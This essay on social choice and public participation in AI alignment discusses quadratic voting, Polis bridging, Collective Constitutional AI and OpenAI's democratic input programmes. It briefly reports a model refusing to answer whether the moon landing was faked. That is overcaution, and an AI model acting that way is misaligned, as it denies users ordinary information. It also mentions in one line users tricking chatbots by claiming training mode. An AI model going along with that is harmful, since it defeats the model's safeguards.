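Collusion undermines quadratic voting. A voter with 100 credits can buy 10 votes for one cause, but two voters with different causes can each split their credits evenly between the two, which gives each cause about 14 votes. Someone who spreads 100 credits over 100 fake accounts gets 100 votes. Quadratic voting also gives a minority little protection when the majority cares too. If 80 people cast one vote each, 20 opponents need more than four votes each to win, so each opponent must spend over sixteen times as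 many credits as each member of the majority. Cohen and Suzor object that quadratic voting doesn't restrain a majority strongly opposed to equity, which is why democracies also have rights.

Buterin proposes to discount the votes of people who usually agree. Each pair of voters gets one vote, which is split among the issues on which they vote alike. In his example, Alice, Bob and Charlie agree on almost everything and would normally outvote David and Eve three to two on one issue. David and Eve agree on no other issue, so their pair's whole vote goes to this one and beats the other side's total of 11/12. The method reduces the influence of fake accounts, which all vote the same way, but it also reduces the influence of a minority whose members agree because they have had the same experiences. That is awkward for a philosophy that values communities. Buterin says the ideal design is an open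 research problem.

### Many local models, or no aggregate at all

Conitzer and colleagues suggest that several AI systems could serve different groups of people, just as diners who can't agree on a restaurant can eat in different places. Tang's *kami* would do roughly this. Suppose half of all users get a utility of 1 from response X and 0 from Y, and the other half the reverse. Any single policy gives an average utility of 0.5, while a model that knows which half each user belongs to can give everyone 1.

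Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) turn this into an algorithm in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*. A single model gives different groups different answers. With enough data, it meets Gölz and colleagues' best bound for every group at once, even when the groups overlap. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite response that the model is free to give, the group's distortion approaches 1. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 when Nash learning gave everyone the same policy.

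Coffee is an easy test case because one person's choice of coffee doesn't harm anyone else. The measure counts only what users get from the responses they receive, so it misses the effects on other people when a system helps with political persuasion or a scam. The developer must also specify the groups in advance. Conitzer and colleagues warn that separate systems could divide people unnecessarily or come into conflict with each other.

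Plex's worry about harms that are visible only from a wider view applies here too, since the system as a whole might not converge on anything that most people would have endorsed at the start. Tang answered that the same local reasoning could be repeated at each higher level, with no single top level. That may work for many disputes, but moving up a level doesn't remove cycles, because the three groups in the chatbot example could also be three communities.

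More fundamentally, Tang rejects aggregation. Coherent extrapolated volition, an older idea in AI safety, would have an AI work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought better. Tang prefers coherent blended volition, which the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed in 2012. People would work out a shared will over time, with the AI as a facilitator. Tang says the AI would be loyal only to people's capacity to connect, not to any individual's preferences or any aggregate of them. People could agree to tolerate their differences, so blending would not mean averaging their preferences.

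This avoids one assumption in Arrow's framework, that preferences are fixed before the rule is applied. But a facilitator must act while people still disagree, and doing nothing favours those who prefer the status quo. Plex suspected that two centuries of blending could produce something that would horrify people today, unless it firmly protected individual agency and human values. Plex found the idea more appealing as a way for humanity to start working out what it wants, and Tang agreed that it could serve as a first step towards coherent extrapolated volition.

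### Bridging

Bridging is the way out that Plurality's supporters have used most in practice. Polis, a tool for large online discussions, lets people submit statements and vote on each other's, sorts the voters into opinion groups, and highlights statements that every group supports. One way to score a statement is to multiply its support in each group. With one group of 80 people and another of 20, this can reverse the majority's order:

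| Statement | Support among the 80 | Support among the 20 | Overall support | Bridging score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 95% | 10% | 78% | 0.095 |
| Y | 65% | 60% | 64% | 0.39 |

There is a good case for choosing Y, which most people in both groups can live with. But counting the 20 as much as the 80 is a political choice, and so is how the groups are drawn. If the same 100 people were sorted into two groups with the same mix of opinions, X would win again, by 0.61 to 0.41. Polis draws the groups statistically from voting patterns, which is better than letting an official do it, but the patterns depend on which statements the organisers seed and remove.

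Bridging may also favour bland statements. Halpern and colleagues call this the classic complaint about Borda, which favours broadly acceptable responses over distinctive ones that people love or hate. The complaint applies even more to multiplication, since strong opposition from one group is enough to give a statement a low score.

### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023, Anthropic and CIP used this kind of bridging to write rules for a chatbot. They asked 1,002 American adults what should go into its constitution, the list of principles that a model uses to judge responses during training. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) report in *Collective Constitutional AI* that the sample was representative by age, gender, income and geography, though it left out people unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators cut the list to 275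 statements, removing duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and requests that couldn't be met through a constitution, such as reporting crimes.

Polis found two opinion groups. The organisers ranked the statements by bridging score and worked down the list until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution. The resulting cut-off was 0.723, and both X and Y in the table above would have fallen below it. A statement equally popular in both groups needed about 85% support in each. That is far more than a majority, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule.

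Contested statements therefore dropped out, although users can still ask the chatbot about contested subjects. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that they left conflicts between the chosen principles to the model. The public constitution favours both the most helpful response and the one least likely to injure anyone, and nobody asked participants what to do when these differ. The model therefore has to combine conflicting principles, which is much the same problem as combining people's conflicting preferences.

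The public's constitution and Anthropic's overlapped by about half. The public's put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often described what the AI should do than what it should avoid. Anthropic then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and human raters found no significant difference in helpfulness. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence, while the other model refused to answer.

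The model shaped by a cross-section of Americans gave answers that were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of American political opinion, across the whole spectrum. This is probably because people had asked for impartiality, so the model declined to give an opinion more often. People don't necessarily want an AI that thinks like them, and a poll of their opinions would not have shown this.

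The experiment did not directly measure whether the model followed its principles. *C3AI* (2025), a later study of how to write such constitutions, noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model follows a specific one.

Critics have also found the public's contributions vague. The Odyssean Institute, which promotes its own method of public deliberation, cites "AI should be more convenient" and "AI should be controlled and have limits", and blames the organisers for giving participants too little context. The final text includes an instruction to choose the response with "the most good qualities". The criticism is fair, and the high cut-off probably made the principles vaguer, since almost everyone can support a principle that rules out nothing. But the public also produced a precise principle against users who trick a chatbot by claiming that it is in training mode, and Anthropic's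 own constitution is vague too, using the word "harmless" six times.

According to its 2024 model card for Claude 3, Anthropic added a principle from the exercise about being understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities. This changed a commercial product, but the change was small given that the process had produced a whole constitution.

### No neutral rule

The theorems don't make public input meaningless. When people mostly agree, as they did on most statements in the Anthropic experiment, most sensible rules for combining preferences give similar answers. The choice of rule matters on questions that deeply divide people, and the experiment left those questions out.

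A company cannot escape the problem by ignoring the public, because it still has to choose whose judgments to use and how to combine them. If it pools the raters' comparisons, it gets something close to the Borda rule. If it first replaces each set of judgments with the majority's verdict, as Halpern and colleagues say many developers do, it gets the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many head-to-head contests they win. If the chief executive decides everything alone, the company has a dictator in Arrow's sense, though it satisfies his other conditions.

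Mishra sensibly recommends that developers publish their voting rules, but developers could also choose those rules more deliberately. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) derives training methods that maximise average welfare while limiting the harm to any individual or group, and illustrates them with people's preferences about kidney allocation, food donations and chatbot responses. Somebody still has to decide how much harm is too much, but publishing the limit at least gives the public something specific to dispute.

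## Whether participation changes who decides

A member of the public who disputes a company's rule needs somebody with a duty to respond, and only some of the arrangements called "democratic" create that duty. A company consults people when it asks for their views and then does as it likes. People have representation when somebody speaks or acts for them, and authority when their decision stands even if the company dislikes it. Authority doesn't depend on resembling the public. A trade union can win binding terms from an employer without such a resemblance, while a random sample of a thousand adults can closely resemble the public and have no authority.

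In Taiwan's assembly on scam advertisements, participants gave advice and a legislature had the authority to act on it. In most experiments run by AI companies, no legislature has that role. Critics accuse supporters of these experiments of techno-utopianism, the belief that better tools can replace struggles over power. They also accuse the companies of legitimacy-washing, or using participation to appear to have consent while still making all the decisions themselves.

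### Can better tools replace politics?

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics*, the political scientists Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han argue that the debate about AI and democracy relies on too narrow a picture of democracy. In that picture, organisers pick citizens at random, the citizens reason together, and software helps them find common ground. Farrell and Han think this picture leaves out politics, in which organised groups with conflicting interests compete for power.

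In *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, published in his newsletter Programmable Mutter, Farrell uses the work of the political theorist Hanna Pitkin to explain what a random sample lacks. Pitkin analysed the idea that an assembly should resemble the people as a map resembles a country. Such an assembly can tell rulers what the public would probably think, but the public never authorised its members to act and can't hold them to account. Outsiders who find its conclusions absurd have nobody to complain to, because the assembly has probably disbanded, and rulers can ignore any conclusions they find inconvenient.

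This is right about samples on their own, but other institutions can supply what a sample lacks. In Ireland, a randomly selected assembly recommended repealing the constitutional ban on abortion, and voters authorised the repeal in a 2018 referendum. Farrell and Han cite President Macron's citizens' assemblies in France as evidence that the approach fails in practice, but the Irish case suggests that much depends on what happens after the assembly.

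Their other main argument is that democracy is stable because losers expect a fair chance of winning later, and so accept defeat. Parties, unions and movements sustain that expectation, since they last long enough to bargain, keep promises and persuade their own members to compromise. A group of strangers who meet once can't do this. Following the philosopher John Dewey, Farrell and Han say that a public forms when people affected by a problem recognise it and act on it together.

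One of their examples is the algorithm that allocates donated kidneys in the United States. Doctors and scientists dominated the debate at first, but later had to include patients and donor families. It took a decade to reach a rule that most of them could accept. Another is ISAIAH, a Minnesota coalition of churches, Islamic centres, childcare workers and others. When the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade in 2022, its progressive Christians were furious, while its Muslim members and some rural members supported the ruling. The leaders had spent years practising how to negotiate such differences. The coalition stayed together and helped pass a large package of social legislation the following year.

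These cases explain persuasively how lasting compromises come about, but both are successes. Farrell and Han acknowledge that civic groups also helped the Nazis rise in Weimar Germany. A decade is a long time to spend on one algorithm when companies release new AI models every few months.

Programmable Mutter's *There's a model for democratizing AI* presents Farrell's own model for democratic control of AI, which is a strike. In 2023 the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA went on strike for several months, partly because film studios wanted permanent rights to AI copies of performers. The union won its members a chance to share in the profits from the technology. Farrell suspected that this would do far more to democratise AI than any number of OpenAI grants. But the actors could withhold labour that the studios needed, while most people who would suffer from a dangerous AI system have nothing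 comparable to withhold.

### How far the charge applies to Plurality

Farrell and Han write about the research on AI and democracy and about OpenAI's call for proposals. They do not mention Plurality, Weyl or Tang, and Weyl and Tang have a decent answer to their critique. *Plurality* also draws on Dewey's account of publics, and it treats groups as at least as important as individuals. Taiwan's digital democracy grew out of a struggle over power, the Sunflower Movement of 2014, in which students occupied the parliament to stop a trade agreement with China. In a 2019 essay, "Why I Am Not a Technocrat", Weyl warned that experts who redesign society by formal methods lose touch with everyone else, and argued that they should make their designs easy for outsiders to criticise.

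The charge fits some of the book's promises better. *Plurality* suggests that its methods could raise economic output by 10% and add two decades to human life. Gains that large would require employers, hospitals and insurers to change how they share money and control, and some of them would lose out. The forecast therefore depends on political victories that the tools can't guarantee. Buterin made nearly the opposite objection, that the book is too modest about technology. He also thought it groups unlike ideas together. That makes the whole programme hard to test, since a success for online deliberation is very little evidence that, for example, quadratic voting works.

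Taiwan's consultation platform vTaiwan is a better test than forecasts of whether participation changes who decides. Civic programmers built it after the Sunflower protests, and it collects opinions through Polis before officials, companies and campaigners meet. Its best-known consultation, in 2015, helped shape the rules for Uber. By 2018 it had handled 26 issues, and its supporters said the government had acted on about 80% of them. But the government had no duty to act on the results, and ministries brought vTaiwan far fewer questions in later years.

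vTaiwan also did not remove the advantages of being organised. Cohen and Suzor cite a study by Yu-Shan Tseng, who found that well-connected citizens mobilised their networks to exploit the rules of vTaiwan and a similar platform in Madrid. Still, nobody treats the online votes as final. *How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?* (Moats and Ganguly, 2024) reports that vTaiwan uses people's statements to start negotiations in person. This is close to the politics that Farrell and Han want, with software in a supporting role.

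*Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) makes a similar distinction. It argues for keeping language models well away from formal democratic decisions, where fair and transparent procedures have value in themselves, but supports using them to help people find information and form political groups. Tang's 2024 assembly, in which software kept time and summarised the discussion, falls somewhere between these two kinds of use.

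### OpenAI's democratic inputs

OpenAI's non-profit arm announced ten grants of $100,000 in *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) for experiments with democratic ways to decide how AI should behave. Each team had to involve at least 500 people. OpenAI supplied a list of questions, such as whether assistants should give medical advice and how they should discuss public figures, but teams could add their own. OpenAI said the results would not bind it, "at least for now", and that the programme would complement government regulation.

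OpenAI limited the programme to model behaviour because it could test changes there. It acknowledged that the public might also decide other matters, including how to distribute the benefits of AI. Farrell objects that this limit left out the questions closest to the company's business, such as who decides when to release a model and who gets the money.

Nearly 1,000 teams applied for OpenAI's grants, and ten won. According to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), one team's American participants produced guidelines, including some on vaccine information, that more than 72% of Democrats, independents and Republicans supported. Many teams found that opinions changed often, sometimes from one day to the next. Some found that the people they recruited online were unusually optimistic about AI. These findings are good reasons for a company not to bind itself to a single survey,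 but they also make it hard to cite one survey as proof of public consent.

OpenAI also worked with CIP on an assembly about which AI risks deserve priority. A transcript from PDIS, a digital innovation office in the Taiwanese government, describes an assembly with OpenAI in June 2023 that appears to be this one. A thousand Americans answered a survey in which they weighed competing values, and together they set the agenda for an online discussion. Letting participants set the agenda addresses a common complaint about company consultations, but OpenAI could still do what it liked with the conclusions.

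Moats and Ganguly interviewed several of the grant-winning teams. Most were happy with the programme and said that OpenAI had not tried to steer them. Many also felt that the company wasn't very interested in the results, and some suspected that it already had a plan. This may be less damning than it sounds, since OpenAI had said from the start that improving the process mattered more than the answers.

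Moats and Ganguly's criticism of the format is stronger. One team told them that OpenAI preferred statements about what an AI should or should not do, so participants mostly proposed solutions and had little chance to say what worried them. Moats and Ganguly tried a more open discussion with a few teachers in Kolkata. They expected the teachers to object to ChatGPT's Western examples, but the teachers didn't mind those. One worried that ChatGPT would produce such similar quizzes all over the country that students could predict the questions. An open discussion also lets people conclude that they don't need AI at all, which is hard to use in an exercise meant to adjust a chatbot.

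Moats and Ganguly also quote Marci Harris of the civic technology group POPVOX, who called non-binding exercises of this kind "market research". Democracy Technologies, a publication about digital participation, asks whether anyone would trust an oil company to fund the public process for regulating oil. It points out that OpenAI's suggested questions left out transparency, copyright in training data and the use of resources. It suspects that such programmes are a new form of lobbying, meant to suggest that the industry can regulate itself.

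The suspicion about motives is speculative, but the conflict of interest doesn't depend on it. Even a sincere company will tend to choose questions whose answers it can accept.

### What the public changed in OpenAI's rules

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes asking about 1,000 people in 19 countries to help revise the Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave. Each participant ranked four possible responses to each of five to twenty prompts and explained their choices. An AI model then ranked the same responses according to the Spec. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

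That 80% is weaker evidence of public approval than it looks, because participants saw responses and not the Spec itself, OpenAI chose the prompts, and the ranking model had learned from earlier data on human preferences. OpenAI acknowledges these limits. Researchers and an automated system turned the disagreements into proposed changes without checking the final proposals with the participants. OpenAI then decided in an internal review which ones to adopt.

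LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) summarises the outcome:

| What was at issue | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Political content for a broad or unspecified audience | Clarified that models may write it |
| Political content tailored to particular audiences | Refused to allow more of it, despite substantial support |
| Erotica for consenting adults | Postponed a change until it had done more research and product work |

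OpenAI was probably right to refuse. Participants considered each prompt in isolation, and a persuasive message that looks harmless on its own could be dangerous if a model wrote a different version for each of a million voters. A good public process needs a way to account for such risks. But here the company decided both that the risk was serious and that it outweighed the public's preference. OpenAI also said it was less likely to adopt changes to rules higher in its hierarchy, so the public had the least influence over the most fundamental rules.

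OpenAI has continued this work with *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a dataset that pairs contested prompts with explicit scoring criteria so that outsiders can see why a crowd preferred one response to another. The dataset should make consultation more informative, but it gives the crowd no more power. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes collective alignment as a public feedback mechanism, which seems accurate.

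### Grading how much power changes hands

Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, offer a way to tell consultation from authority. Their Democracy Levels grade a process by how much of the decision the company, or another body that would otherwise decide alone, hands over:

| Level | What the public process does |
|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing; the company decides alone |
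| L1 | Gives advice when the company asks for it |
| L2 | Writes a rule that takes effect unless the company changes or vetoes it under criteria fixed in advance |
| L3 | Makes a binding decision |
| L4 | Makes binding decisions and starts automatically, for example whenever a company plans to deploy a new model |
| L5 | Also decides when and how public processes take place |

Ovadya and colleagues place Anthropic and CIP's Collective Constitutional AI at L1, along with Meta's Community Forums, which consult representative groups about AI. By the same definitions, OpenAI's Model Spec exercise is L1. Meta's Oversight Board reaches L4 when it rules on individual posts, because Meta has to comply, but its advice on general policy is only L1 and its members don't represent the public. The board shows that a technology company can bind itself to an outside body's decisions, at least when little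 is at stake for the company.

No AI company seems to have bound itself in 2025 or 2026 to a decision made by the public about its models. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) says that major AI companies have explored democratic governance of alignment but do not seem to have meaningfully adopted it. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) finds that participants in existing projects give input but have no power over the final model.

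*Positive Alignment* (2026) views these projects more favourably, calling them the clearest existing routes from public deliberation to a model's behaviour. It says they help validate a model's constitution as the judgment of the wider community and not just of a small engineering team. At L1, however, the small team still chooses which of the community's judgments to use. Critics who complain of legitimacy-washing worry about treating the resulting constitution as the community's judgment.

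Ovadya and colleagues don't want companies to jump to L5. If the participants are unrepresentative, badly informed or easy to manipulate, a binding process locks in a bad decision. They see early experiments as practice for the companies, the organisers and the public. They also argue that governments alone are not enough, because companies know more about their systems, can act faster and operate across borders, and because some governments are undemocratic.

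The framework is most useful for exposing exaggerated claims. Anthropic's experiment could have reached L2 if the company had fixed in advance how it would merge, edit, accept or reject the public's principles. This would have taken little effort, and Anthropic could have kept a veto. Companies rarely seem to take even this step, which is better evidence for the critics than any guess about motives.

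Why a company would move up the levels is less clear. Ovadya and colleagues argue that companies would lose less by sharing power than from a collapse in public trust, forced reorganisation under antitrust law or a rush to comply with new regulation. This gives companies a reason to *look* legitimate, but an advisory process may be enough for that.

### Building power outside the companies

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich thinks more participation is the wrong remedy. In "Against 'Democratizing AI'", he argues that participation takes a lot of time and money, which creates injustices of its own. He also argues that it duplicates institutions that already govern AI, and that popular processes overlook moral problems. He would prefer to make the agencies and executives that carry out collective decisions more democratic.

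This is a strong argument against spending people's time on consultations that change nothing. It is weaker where no capable agency exists, or where the agency learns about a new system only after its release. Ovadya and colleagues are right that companies can move faster than governments, but a fast process does little for the public if the company can ignore the result.

Cohen and Suzor focus on whether people can challenge a decision after a company has made it. They set three conditions. People need to be able to organise, because most appeal procedures deal with one person's complaint at a time. Data cooperatives, for example, could bargain with developers on behalf of everyone whose data they hold. Power also needs to be divided among bodies independent enough to check one another. And the public needs sources of information that the company doesn't control, such as independent audits,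 public reports of incidents and legal rights to request documents.

Cohen and Suzor use the example of OpenAI's board to show why a formal power to intervene may not be enough. In November 2023 the non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman, but it never gave staff and investors a clear and persuasive reason. Employees threatened to resign, investors applied pressure, and Altman soon returned. Cohen and Suzor would rather have many partly independent checks than one body with the power to overrule another. They also want secure positions for auditors and ethics staff, since companies tend to dissolve ethics boards that become inconvenient.

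By these standards, the Model Spec exercise did badly on organisation, because participants answered separately, and on the division of power, because OpenAI reviewed its own proposals. It did better on information, because OpenAI published the dataset. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) argues that collective input should also extend to the infrastructure and objectives behind an AI system, and that people should ask how their input turns into influence.

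CIP also wants to go beyond consultations that companies control. It published *A Roadmap to Democratic AI* in 2024, and it has proposed councils of randomly selected citizens to settle trade-offs, with mechanisms for carrying their decisions into the rules that models and platforms follow. Two of its later projects fit Cohen and Suzor's third condition. Global Dialogues regularly surveys people in many countries about AI, and Weval lets outsiders write and publish tests of AI models. Neither can make a company act, but they make it harder for a company to be the only source of evidence about what people want and how its models behave.

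Farrell criticizes the effort but warns against dismissing all of it as just for show. In Programmable Mutter, he says that many people working on AI and democracy are sincere, and that they fight difficult internal battles for resources because their work does not visibly increase profits. He expects those battles to get harder as the work moves from reporting what the public thinks towards giving the public control.
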